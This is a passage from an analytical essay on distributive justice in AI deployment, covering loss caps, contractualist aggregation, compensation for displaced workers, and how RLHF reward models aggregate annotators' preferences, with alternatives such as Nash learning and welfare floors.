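Whether a high price protects workers therefore depends on how firms adopt AI. A publisher that chooses between a translator and a chatbot for each document may return to the translator when the chatbot becomes more expensive. A modest price rise probably will not lead a company to reopen a call centre it has closed. A high price protects the call centre's workers only if it comes before the company switches and is high enough to prevent the switch.

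Athey and Scott Morton also show why regulating a single price may fail. An AI supplier can charge a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. The usage fee raises the cost of every product made with AI, and the access fee reduces the number of firms that can afford to enter the market. If a government caps one fee, the supplier can raise the other. They recommend regulating both fees and helping displaced workers move into sectors such as health care and education, where their work would still be valuable.

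## Limits on individual loss, and compensation

Version B of the 1,000-person case passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, and income weights change that result only at values of η that few economists would defend. But ten people who earn $60,000 lose $8,000 each so that 990 others can gain $100 each. Anyone who thinks this is too much for the ten to lose needs a rule that restricts or replaces the total-benefit test, or a way to compensate them.

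### Maximin, leximin and floors

*Maximin*, which economists take from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is the rule of judging outcomes by the worst-off person. It rules out versions A and B, and also the arrangement in which 800 poor people lose $100 each, because the lowest income falls from $20,000 to $19,900.

Maximin protects the people with the lowest incomes, who may not be the people who lose. If the ten losers in version B had earned $120,000, the same losses would leave them far above everyone else. The lowest income would rise from $60,000 to $60,100, so the deployment would pass.

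Maximin also takes no account of anyone except the worst-off. If we add one person to version A who earns $10,000 and whom the deployment does not affect, the lowest income is $10,000 in both outcomes, so maximin ranks them equally. Sen proposed a refinement, *leximin*, which breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Here the second-lowest income falls from $20,000 to $12,000, so leximin rejects the deployment.

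Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions. A society could satisfy it through taxes and public services while allowing many deployments like version B, so applying maximin to a single release is stricter than what he proposed.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters is whether people have enough, and not how they compare with one another. The strictest form of this *sufficiency* view is a *welfare floor*, a level below which no person or group may be pushed, whatever the total gain. A floor of $15,000 would stop version A and allow version B. A milder form adds up how far people fall short of a threshold z:

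S = Σ max(0, z − yᵢ).

With z at $15,000, version A creates a shortfall of $30,000 and version B creates none. Simply counting the people below the threshold would be a mistake, because with z at $50,000 the ten losers in version A start below it, and the count would stay the same however much they lost.

Ruan (2026) also includes a floor in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, treating value as "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", so gains elsewhere cannot make up for pushing people below a critical level. Ruan leaves the formulas and their calibration to later work.

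### A cap on what one person can lose

None of these rules looks at the size of a loss directly. A cap does. If Lᵢ is person i's loss and yᵢ is their income, a cap of c permits a decision only if

Lᵢ / yᵢ ≤ c for every person i.

With a cap of 10%, version B fails, because $8,000 is 13.3% of $60,000. Version A also fails, at 40%. The case with 800 poor losers passes, because $100 is 0.5% of $20,000. With income weights at η = 1, version B passes and the case with 800 poor losers fails.

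A cap on individual loss needs to be combined with a test of total benefit, since a release that cost everyone 9% of their income would satisfy a 10% cap. The cap also has to apply to the combined loss from multiple decisions. Two releases that each cost a translator 7% of her income would pass separately, although together they would reduce it by 13.5%. If different companies made the two releases, neither company's assessment would show the combined loss.

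### Comparing complaints

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* holds that an action is right only if it is justifiable to each person it affects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains that this means comparing individual complaints, without adding them up, and choosing the action that minimises the strongest one. In version B, a loser could complain of losing $8,000 if the company released the model, while a winner could complain only of missing $100 if the company held it back. The losers' complaint is stronger, and would still be stronger if there were 990 million winners. The number of people with each complaint matters only when the complaints are equally strong.

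Many people find this right in some cases and absurd in others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends an intermediate view called Aggregate Relevant Claims, a form of *limited aggregation*. On this view, a person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain from help and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

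Under this rule, saving enough people from paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but sparing any number of people a day's mild headache cannot. Utilitarianism lets either harm outweigh the life if enough people face it, and maximin lets neither do so. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) cites a survey of 532 people in which 64% gave answers that fit limited aggregation, 31% gave maximin's and 4% gave utilitarian ones. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so the result is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But the public's reaction to a real case also fits limited aggregation. In 1990, Oregon officials recommended on grounds of cost-effectiveness that public health insurance put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

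Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by imagining each person weighing their own claim against the strongest competing one, with as much concern for themselves as morality permits. Someone may use their own resources to prevent their own paraplegia rather than save a dying stranger, but not to prevent their own headache.

It is not obvious whether a $100 gain is relevant to an $8,000 loss. Most people think they may keep $100 even if giving it up would spare a stranger a loss of $8,000. By Voorhoeve's test, the winners' claims in version B would then count, and together they would outweigh the losers' claims. But Voorhoeve limits his argument to public help with naturally occurring harms, and a deployment causes the losses at issue. Hardly anyone thinks they may take $8,000 from a stranger to gain $100. Competing with someone for clients falls between declining to help them and taking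 their money, which is probably why people disagree about version B.

The table applies the rules to the three arrangements when everyone knows who will lose. The last two rows weight each dollar by income (η = 1) because a worse-off person has a stronger claim.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | 800 poor people lose $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Floor of $15,000 | Passes only without the ten losses | Passes | Passes |
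| Cap of 10% of income | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Strongest complaint | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Limited aggregation | Fails | Passes only if $100 is relevant to $8,000 | Fails |

Limited aggregation can give inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim against it. A release gives 100 people $1,000 each and costs ten people $3,000 each, all on similar incomes. Every claim counts, and the gains outweigh the losses by $100,000 to $30,000. Now add two people who gain $6,000 each and one who loses $5,000. Taken alone, these additions favour the release by $12,000 to $5,000. But $1,000 is less than a quarter of $5,000, so the original gains no longer count, and the losses outweigh the remaining gains by $35,000 to $12,000. A company could therefore change the verdict on a product by choosing what to bundle with it.

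Joe Horton presents reversals like this as one half of a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. Hart disputes the dilemma in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Patrick Tomlin raised related worries in *On Limited Aggregation*, and Mann defends the position against them in *The relevance view*. Voorhoeve replies to a similar objection that ordinary morality already works this way. You may keep your spare room empty rather than give it to an asylum seeker. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead. The promise changes what you should do even though you do not keep it. The example makes such reversals less strange, but it does little to help an assessor who needs a stable answer.

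### Judging a risk before or after it falls

Suppose again that nobody knows who will lose in version B, because the losses come from errors that could affect anyone. Each person's expected gain is $19, and all but the most cautious would accept the risk. Nobody has a complaint against the deployment when it is judged *ex ante*, by people's prospects beforehand. But someone will almost certainly lose $8,000, and that person has a much stronger complaint *ex post*, judged by how things turn out, than anyone who would have missed out on $100. Similarly, the deployment meets the 10% cap if the cap applies to expected losses, but almost certainly exceeds it if the cap applies to actual losses.

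Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying. The third saves 999,000 children, and doctors already know which 1,000 it won't save. Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, and the first to the third. On the ex post view, the first is the right choice because some children die under either of the others.

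Frick's argument starts with a single child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 and the first a value of 8. Anyone acting only for that child would choose the second vaccine, and the same is true for each of the million children. Whatever happens, every family can be told that the choice was in their own child's interest when the doctors made it, but nobody could say that to the families of the 1,000 named children.

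Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it because it makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose doctors identify the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine cannot help, and then a computer failure destroys the list. The same children will die, but as far as anyone knows, each child again has a 99.9% chance of survival, so Frick's view now permits the vaccine.

In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes and makes you choose between his killing the one in the last box and his permanently disfiguring the other 25, which would leave them at 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the person in the last box dies and 9.52 if the others are disfigured, so the ex ante view favors letting that person die. Contractualists set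 out to prevent this kind of result, in which many small harms outweigh one death.

An AI company's ignorance of who will lose is partly its own choice. If the ten losers are translators, a company that never broke its results down by occupation could truthfully tell each of the 1,000 people that their prospects looked good. Frick has a partial answer, because he excuses ignorance in a case where finding the victims would be very expensive, but that excuse is much weaker for a company that already holds usage data by occupation.

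The ex post view has difficulty with large numbers of users. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million chance of a severe loss, the chance that at least one of them suffers it is about 63%. With 800 million users, it is practically certain. Rüger would take account of the probability that someone ends up with a strong complaint, but this hardly helps when that probability is close to one.

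Frick acknowledges that his view also has a limit. Suppose a mine can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety, cutting the risk of death for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%. The trapped miner has the strongest ex ante claim, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 future miners it would save 20, and Frick thinks that at some point the total loss of life has to count. Rüger objects that a theory explains very little if its defenders turn to other principles whenever its answers look wrong.

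Some philosophers try to combine the two views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. Tomi Francis argues that it is sometimes right to remove a small risk of serious harm from a great many people instead of sparing a few people the same harm for certain.

Insurance would make version B of the deployment acceptable on either view. If each winner paid $81 into a fund and each loser received $8,019 from it, all 1,000 people would end up $19 ahead.

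### Vetoes, delay, arbitrary lines and levelling down

A strict limit can let one person's loss block large benefits. Suppose a release would bring $1,000 to each of ten million people and cost one person who earns $60,000 a year $8,000. A cap of 10% of income would stop $10 billion of gains. Defenders of the cap can apply it to losses after compensation, so that a payment of $2,000 would be enough. In version B, bringing all ten losses down to the cap would cost $20,000 and leave $79,000 of the winners' gains. Nobody could hold out for a million dollars, because the cap depends on the measured loss and not on consent. The objection remains strong where money cannot repair the loss. A floor that forbids any added risk of death would rule out nearly everything, and limited aggregation is more plausible there.

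Delaying a deployment can also harm people. Suppose a diagnostic system would save five patients a year and cost ten medical typists $8,000 each. A cap on losses measured against the present would include the typists' losses but not the patients', because the patients never had the benefit. Scanlon's test handles this better, because a patient's complaint against delay is far stronger than a typist's against release. A defensible cap would need an exception for cases where delay would harm someone more than release would. In version B, delay costs nobody more than $100, but only because the case stipulates it. An average gain of $100 could include a few people for whom the product is worth thousands, so an assessor who limits large losses has to look for large gains as well.

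Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Version B fails a cap of 10% and passes one of 15%, and no argument shows that 10% is correct. Speed limits are also arbitrary, but most people prefer them to having none. The rule can also be gradual. Voorhoeve discusses a Dutch health proposal that would fund treatments for moderate and large burdens up to a cost that rises with severity. The limit per year of healthy life is €80,000 multiplied by the annual burden, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a burden of 0.5 would justify spending €40,000. A loss cap becomes gradual if exceeding it requires a payment for the excess instead of triggering a ban. In version B, a loss of $6,001 would then require a payment of $1.

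The last objection is *levelling down*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit raised against people who value equality for its own sake. After the deployment in version B, taking $8,100 from each winner would make everyone equal at $52,000 and help nobody. Similarly, a developer could equalise failure rates of 2% and 20% by making the system fail 20% of the time for everyone. Egalitarians usually reply that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall. The objection has little force against limits on loss. Leximin ranks levelling down as worse, and the winners would have a strong complaint against it. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally because the lowest income is $52,000 either way, which is another reason to prefer leximin.

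### Paying the losers

Full compensation would make version B a Pareto improvement and remove most of the conflict between the total and the limits, but it would use up $80,000 of the $99,000 gained, leaving only $19,000 to cover any waste. A fund that paid $8,000 on every claim could pay 12 claims, which covers the ten valid ones and only two mistaken ones. Strict checks would prevent mistaken payments but would also delay help and turn away some people who deserve it.

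The United States made this trade-off for 60 years with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces the idea back to Kaldor. Congress created the programme in 1962 with conditions so strict that officials approved none of the first 26 petitions in more than six years. After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, the programme certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Under the Reagan administration, the approval rate fell to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, from 81% in 1980.

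Evaluations of TAA's effect on participants have produced conflicting results. In a study the government published in 2012, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years the participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much working time to training that the net cost to society was $53,802 per participant. Mathematica acknowledged that four years may have been too short a follow-up period, and that the Great Recession may have distorted the comparison.

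The economist Benjamin Hyman later used a better method. Some government investigators approved many more petitions than others did in the same industry, so whether a worker got help depended partly on luck. Workers whose petitions succeeded gave up about $10,000 in income while training and earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The benefit faded over time only in states with short training.

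The strongest evidence concerns *wage insurance*, which covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could receive up to half the difference for up to two years, without having to train. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records on 76,500 workers to compare people just above and below the age limit. To remove the effect of other programmes that change at 50, they also used data on workers whose petitions had failed. Eligibility raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. It also raised earnings over four years by more than $18,000, from a base of about $68,600, not counting the insurance payments.

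Most of this gain came from people returning to work sooner. Extra tax revenue and lower unemployment payments more than covered the government's costs, so this compensation involved none of the waste assumed in the earlier examples. Hyman and colleagues warn that the result might not hold if a scheme covered a much larger share of displaced workers, because they would then be competing for the same jobs. The findings also come from people who lost their jobs at around 50, whereas the evidence of AI's effects is strongest for workers around 25.

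In version B, a scheme that replaced half the lost pay would reduce each loss to $4,000, or 6.7% of income. That would satisfy the 10% cap while the payments lasted.

TAA's larger failure was that it reached too few workers. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that the United States lost as many as two million jobs to competition from China in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Workers often waited months or years for help. The programme's authority to accept new workers ended on 1 July 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025), by March 2025 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the department had no power to carry out.

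### Compensation schemes for AI

Most American plans to help workers who lose out to AI were still proposals in late 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, which concentrated on collecting data and supporting training. Later bills would put more money behind workers:

| Proposal | What it would do | When help would arrive |
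|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, October 2026 | Set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and pay for longer in downturns | After a job loss; up to 52 weeks if unemployment reaches 8.5% |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act, September 2026 | Use money from the AI industry for training, paid work and a stronger safety net | Partly before displacement |
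| Tax on AI tokens, September 2026 | Fund jobs in construction, infrastructure and care | If AI causes mass unemployment |

The details come from *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and supporters' statements in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, so a tax on tokens would rise with use.

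A trigger based on the unemployment rate is a poor safeguard against concentrated losses, because the rate covers the whole workforce and would barely move if every translator in the country lost their job. The minimum standards and wider coverage in the October bill would matter more to translators, especially freelancers.

Some proposals distinguish between mild and severe disruption. *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, with an income guarantee if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting. Anthropic also arranges its policy proposals in tiers, and only the highest addresses what to do if the link between work and income breaks. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) estimates the cost of similar insurance.

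The Australian state of Victoria announced a $14 million plan in mid-2026. It includes $8.2 million for a "career rescue scheme" for workers in at-risk industries, according to FBC News' *Rescue package to shield workers from AI-driven cuts* (2026). If all of that went to $8,000 payments, the scheme could help about 1,000 people.

Any scheme that compensates only people harmed by AI needs a way to identify them. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and Trade Adjustment Assistance had similar trouble attributing them to imports, which are easier to trace. Equitable Growth therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those whom AI affects in unusual ways. It also suggests making people in high-risk occupations automatically eligible once they lose their jobs. Automatic eligibility would pay some people whom AI did not harm.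 But as Equitable Growth points out, it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason.

The evidence of loss is strongest for young people whom employers never hired, and help for displaced workers would still miss many of them. They have no previous wage to insure and often no right to unemployment benefits. Training and paid work experience could reach them. Erika McEntarfer, a former labour statistics commissioner who supports the Make AI Work for Americans Act, praised it for including people "just starting out".

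## How training on human preferences combines people

Compensation reaches people after they have lost something, but a developer could apply weights and limits earlier, while training a model, because training already combines many people's preferences into one objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually combine these preferences without stating a rule for doing so. They pool people's choices between answers and fit a single reward to them. That reward can favour an answer that harms a minority more than it benefits everyone else.

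### From labels to one reward

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on this problem and set out the usual procedure. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. From these labels, developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score r. They generally use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that someone picks answer A over answer B depends on the gap between the scores:

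Pr(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one unit gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of six units gives it 99.8%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

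The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer only one score, so it treats disagreement between annotators as random error. That is reasonable when annotators disagree about whether a sum is correct, but not when they need different things.

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a common painkiller. Answer A is short, and answer B adds a warning that matters only to people with kidney disease. Of the users, 90% prefer A by 0.5 units, and the 10% with kidney disease prefer B by 6 units. The average preference for A is

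0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6 = −0.15,

so B is better by 0.15 units per person. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve, someone in the majority picks A 62.2% of the time and someone in the minority picks it 0.2% of the time. Pooling their labels gives

0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.002 ≈ 0.56.

A wins 56% of the choices, so the best-fitting reward for A is ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24 units higher than for the alternative. RLHF therefore fails here even by the utilitarian standard of adding up welfare, which gives the minority no special protection.

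Further training can magnify the error. If the original model gave each answer half the time, A's share after training would be

e^(0.24s) / (1 + e^(0.24s)),

where s is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With s at 1, the model would give A 56% of the time, and with s at 10, 92%. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair and discard the rest as noise. With enough annotators per pair, every label they kept would favour A.

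### Why strong preferences count for so little

The minority in the painkiller case could not change the result by having more at stake. The majority's choices alone give A 56% of all labels, so A would still win if the warning were worth 6,000 units to each person with kidney disease. With these preferences, a minority would need to supply almost 20% of the labels for its preferred option to win, however much its members stood to lose.

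Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a similar example in which 70% of people prefer an option by one unit, and RLHF selects it no matter how strongly the other 30% dislike it. They also show that when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they pick a given answer, so the people with the firmest preferences get the least weight. On the painkiller question, that variance is 0.235 for someone in the majority and 0.0025 for someone in the minority.

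The problem arises because the Bradley–Terry curve bends. The curve is nearly straight over small differences in preference, so pooling choices works almost like adding up preferences. If every preference in the example were a tenth as strong, A would win only 49.7% of the choices and the reward would correctly favour B. Over large differences the curve flattens, so extra strength of feeling hardly changes anyone's choices. RLHF therefore approximates a sum of preferences poorly when a few people have a lot to lose.

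The figure of 6 units is open to question. The Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, but people may choose consistently because the difference is easy to see, and someone who cares a great deal may still find two answers hard to tell apart. Robbins's objection also applies, since no label shows that one person's unit equals another's. These doubts make it hard to say how much welfare RLHF loses, but they do not make the pooled reward a valid measure of total welfare, which would also need comparable units. Developers can also use evidence from outside the labels, and can safely assume that kidney damage is worse than reading an unnecessary sentence.

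### A Borda count of the answers that were sampled

In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell connected reward models to the *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model that has unlimited data and can assign any score to each answer ranks the answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random answer from the set that developers compare.

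Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always follows their own ranking. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A. One defence of this result is that B is a compromise, because nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

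But B wins only because developers included C. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. If C is just a clumsier version of B, including it gives no information about what people want. Adding paraphrases could also protect a smaller group by accident. If only 10% preferred B to A, B would overtake A once developers had added nine inferior paraphrases of B, with B winning 91% of its comparisons and A winning 90%. This is a practical problem because language models often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity.

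Ge and colleagues (2024) found a more basic failure, in which a reward model can rank answer X below answer Y even when every annotator prefers X. The model uses the same parameters to score all answers, so fitting some comparisons may make it get another wrong. Suppose a crude reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. Everyone prefers a 100-word answer to a padded 110-word version, and a thorough 200-word answer to both. The two comparisons with the 200-word answer outweigh the other one, so the model rewards length and ranks the padded answer above the 100-word one. Real reward models use far more than word counts, but according to Halpern and colleagues, later work extended the result to richer models.

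### How much welfare the labels can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far training on labels can fall short of the best average outcome. They give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer. The chance that the person picks x over y is σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so a higher β means that people more reliably choose what they prefer. A training method's *distortion* is the worst value, over all possible populations, of

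best achievable average utility / average utility under the trained model.

A value of 1 would be perfect. The painkiller case corresponds to a β of 6. If each person's less preferred answer is worth nothing to them, a model that always gives A has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.45 ≈ 1.33.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

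Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number. Gölz and colleagues do not show that it reaches that limit, but when β is large it can reach at least about β, which is roughly twice the best possible guarantee.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
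|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.01 | 9.09 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The proof of the best possible guarantee uses an example in which a minority has a lot at stake. With β at 6, 13% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 87% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. The minority's strong preferences and the majority's weak ones cancel out, so every answer wins half its comparisons with every other. The special answer is worth three times as much on average as any other, but no amount of comparison data would reveal which one it is.

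With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and the error can also favour a minority. Suppose 99% of people value answer c at 1, a at one sixth and b at 0, while 1% value only b. The original model almost never produces c, so the choice is effectively between a and b. On average, a is worth 0.165 and b is worth 0.01. But if nearly all the comparisons involve c, b beats c 1.24% of the time and a beats c only 1.16% of the time, so b gets the higher reward. This example requires an extreme mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers the model can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

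They recommend an alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback*, which has no reward model. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head choices. They prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee on how much average utility can be lost, with or without the penalty. That guarantee does not limit what any one person loses. In the painkiller case, A wins 56% of the choices, so without the penalty Nash learning would give A every time.

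The same issue affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model may be worth less to the average user than one ranked below it.

Developers could recover some of the missing information by asking each person more than once. If everyone in the painkiller case had the same 56% chance of picking A, 51% of them would give the same answer twice. With the 90/10 split, 58% would. Developers could infer from the extra consistency that some people have much firmer preferences than others, but only if they record who gave which label. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences. A developer could then train for any social welfare function. Response times may also carry information about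 how strongly people feel.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover average utility from ordinary labels by changing how developers fit the reward. Standard fitting is designed to match how often people choose each answer. Their *sign estimator* is designed only to rank the more popular answer in each pair higher, regardless of how much more popular it is. They prove that this gives the same ranking as average utility if disagreement is symmetrical, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount.

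They tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model simulations of people who had each answered about 500 survey questions. Across 43,834 pairs of answers, the standard reward's ranking differed from that of the twins' average utility about 12% of the time, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. The twins' disagreements were not symmetrical, so the method can help even when its main assumption fails.

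The sign estimator is unlikely to help with concentrated losses, because a large loss to a few people makes the distribution of preferences asymmetrical almost by definition. In the painkiller case, the average preference for A is −0.15. Most people are 0.65 above that average, and the minority is 5.85 below it. The sign estimator still selects A because it is the more popular answer.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

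Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed *MaxMin-RLHF*, which applies the maximin rule to groups of annotators. Developers first sort annotators into groups with similar preferences. They do this by assigning people to the group whose reward best fits their labels, refitting each group's reward, and repeating the process. They then train the model to make the worst-off group's expected reward as high as possible:

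maximise over models: min(R₁, R₂, …, R_K),

where R_k is the expected reward for group k.

MaxMin-RLHF is designed to protect the worst-off group, but it can give a minority with a lot at stake less than a correct utilitarian sum would. To identify the worst-off group, developers need a zero point for each group's reward, and labels show only differences between answers. If the less preferred answer in the painkiller case is worth zero to each group, MaxMin-RLHF would give B, the answer with the warning, about 7.7% of the time, because both groups would then get 0.46 units on average. If zero is instead the result of picking an answer at random, it would give B half the time. The utilitarian sum would always give B, so people with kidney disease would see the warning less often under MaxMin-RLHF with either zero point.

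The groups can also be unreliable. When Aouad and colleagues tried the sorting step on their digital twins, two groups did better than a single pooled reward, but three or five groups did worse than two.

*Group-robust training* uses groups that developers define in advance. In a version that Ramesh and colleagues published in 2024, the developer minimises the largest training loss in any group, so a good fit to the majority cannot make up for a poor fit to another group. Training loss measures how closely the model fits a group's recorded choices, not how much the group benefits from the model.

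*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) aims at welfare directly. Its method can give different answers to members of different groups, and it extends the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every group at once, even when groups overlap. The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. For each of six groups, including the whole population, they divided the welfare from the best fixed mix of coffees by the welfare the group got, so lower is better. For the worst group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12.

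Nash learning raised the average rating but left several groups worse off than a random coffee would have. The evidence is stronger for this pattern than for the size of the effects, because Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement and had already seen some of the data. Small groups are also the hardest to serve accurately, as in disaggregated evaluation, because each group's error depends on how many comparisons its own members supply.

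Personalised answers would resolve the painkiller case if the chatbot knew who had kidney disease, but they cannot resolve a conflict in which one decision affects several people, such as who should receive a donated kidney.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes maximin, consensus and weighting by population as rules that "encode different normative priorities". Choosing among them is a moral decision as well as a technical one.

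### Welfare floors as limits on training

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer could maximise total welfare while setting a minimum for each person. A choice between two options is described by a list of numbers, α, for how the options differ on features such as length or tone. Each person n has another list, θₙ, for how much they care about each feature. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives α·θₙ, the amount by which that person prefers the first option.

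If the model picks the first option with probability p, its *impact vector* is

ψ = average over all choices of α × (p − ½).

Person n's welfare, compared with picking at random, is then

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ.

The impact vector simplifies the problem because welfare depends on a model's internal parameters in a complicated way but is linear in ψ. The impact vectors that some model can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, form a convex shape with flat sides. Finding the one with the highest total welfare is a standard linear optimisation problem. A floor bₙ on person n's welfare becomes

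θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ,

which cuts off part of the shape with another flat side. Once the developer has found the best point that remains, there is a set of model parameters that produces it or comes as close as desired.

In an example with two equally common questions, the first is the painkiller question, but the minority prefers B by 4 units instead of 6, so the sum now narrowly favours A, by 0.45 to 0.40. On the second question, the majority prefers answer C by 2 units and the same minority prefers D by 2. With one feature per question, the majority's preferences are (0.5, 2) and the minority's are (−4, −2).

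| Rule | How often the model gives A | How often it gives C | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 100% | +0.63 | −1.50 | +0.41 |
| A random person decides each question | 90% | 90% | +0.50 | −1.20 | +0.33 |
| RLHF, matching the labels | 56% | 80% | +0.32 | −0.43 | +0.25 |
| Highest total with a floor of 0 | 25% | 100% | +0.44 | 0 | +0.39 |

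The floor requires −4ψ₁ − 2ψ₂ ≥ 0 for the minority. The way to meet it with the smallest loss to the average is to leave the answer to the second question unchanged and give B three quarters of the time on the first, where the minority gains eight units for every unit the majority loses. The average falls by only about 5%. In this example, both groups do better with the floor than under RLHF.

A binding floor acts as extra weight on the people it protects. If each minority member had a weight of 1.125 and everyone else a weight of 1, the two sides of the painkiller question would balance:

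0.9 × 0.5 = 0.1 × 1.125 × 4 = 0.45.

The weighted sum would then accept any mix of A and B, including the one that meets the floor, and would still favour C on the second question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The best outcome with floors also maximises

Σ (wₙ + ηₙ) θₙ · ψ,

where wₙ is person n's original weight and ηₙ is the extra weight. The extra weight is zero for anyone whose floor does not bind.

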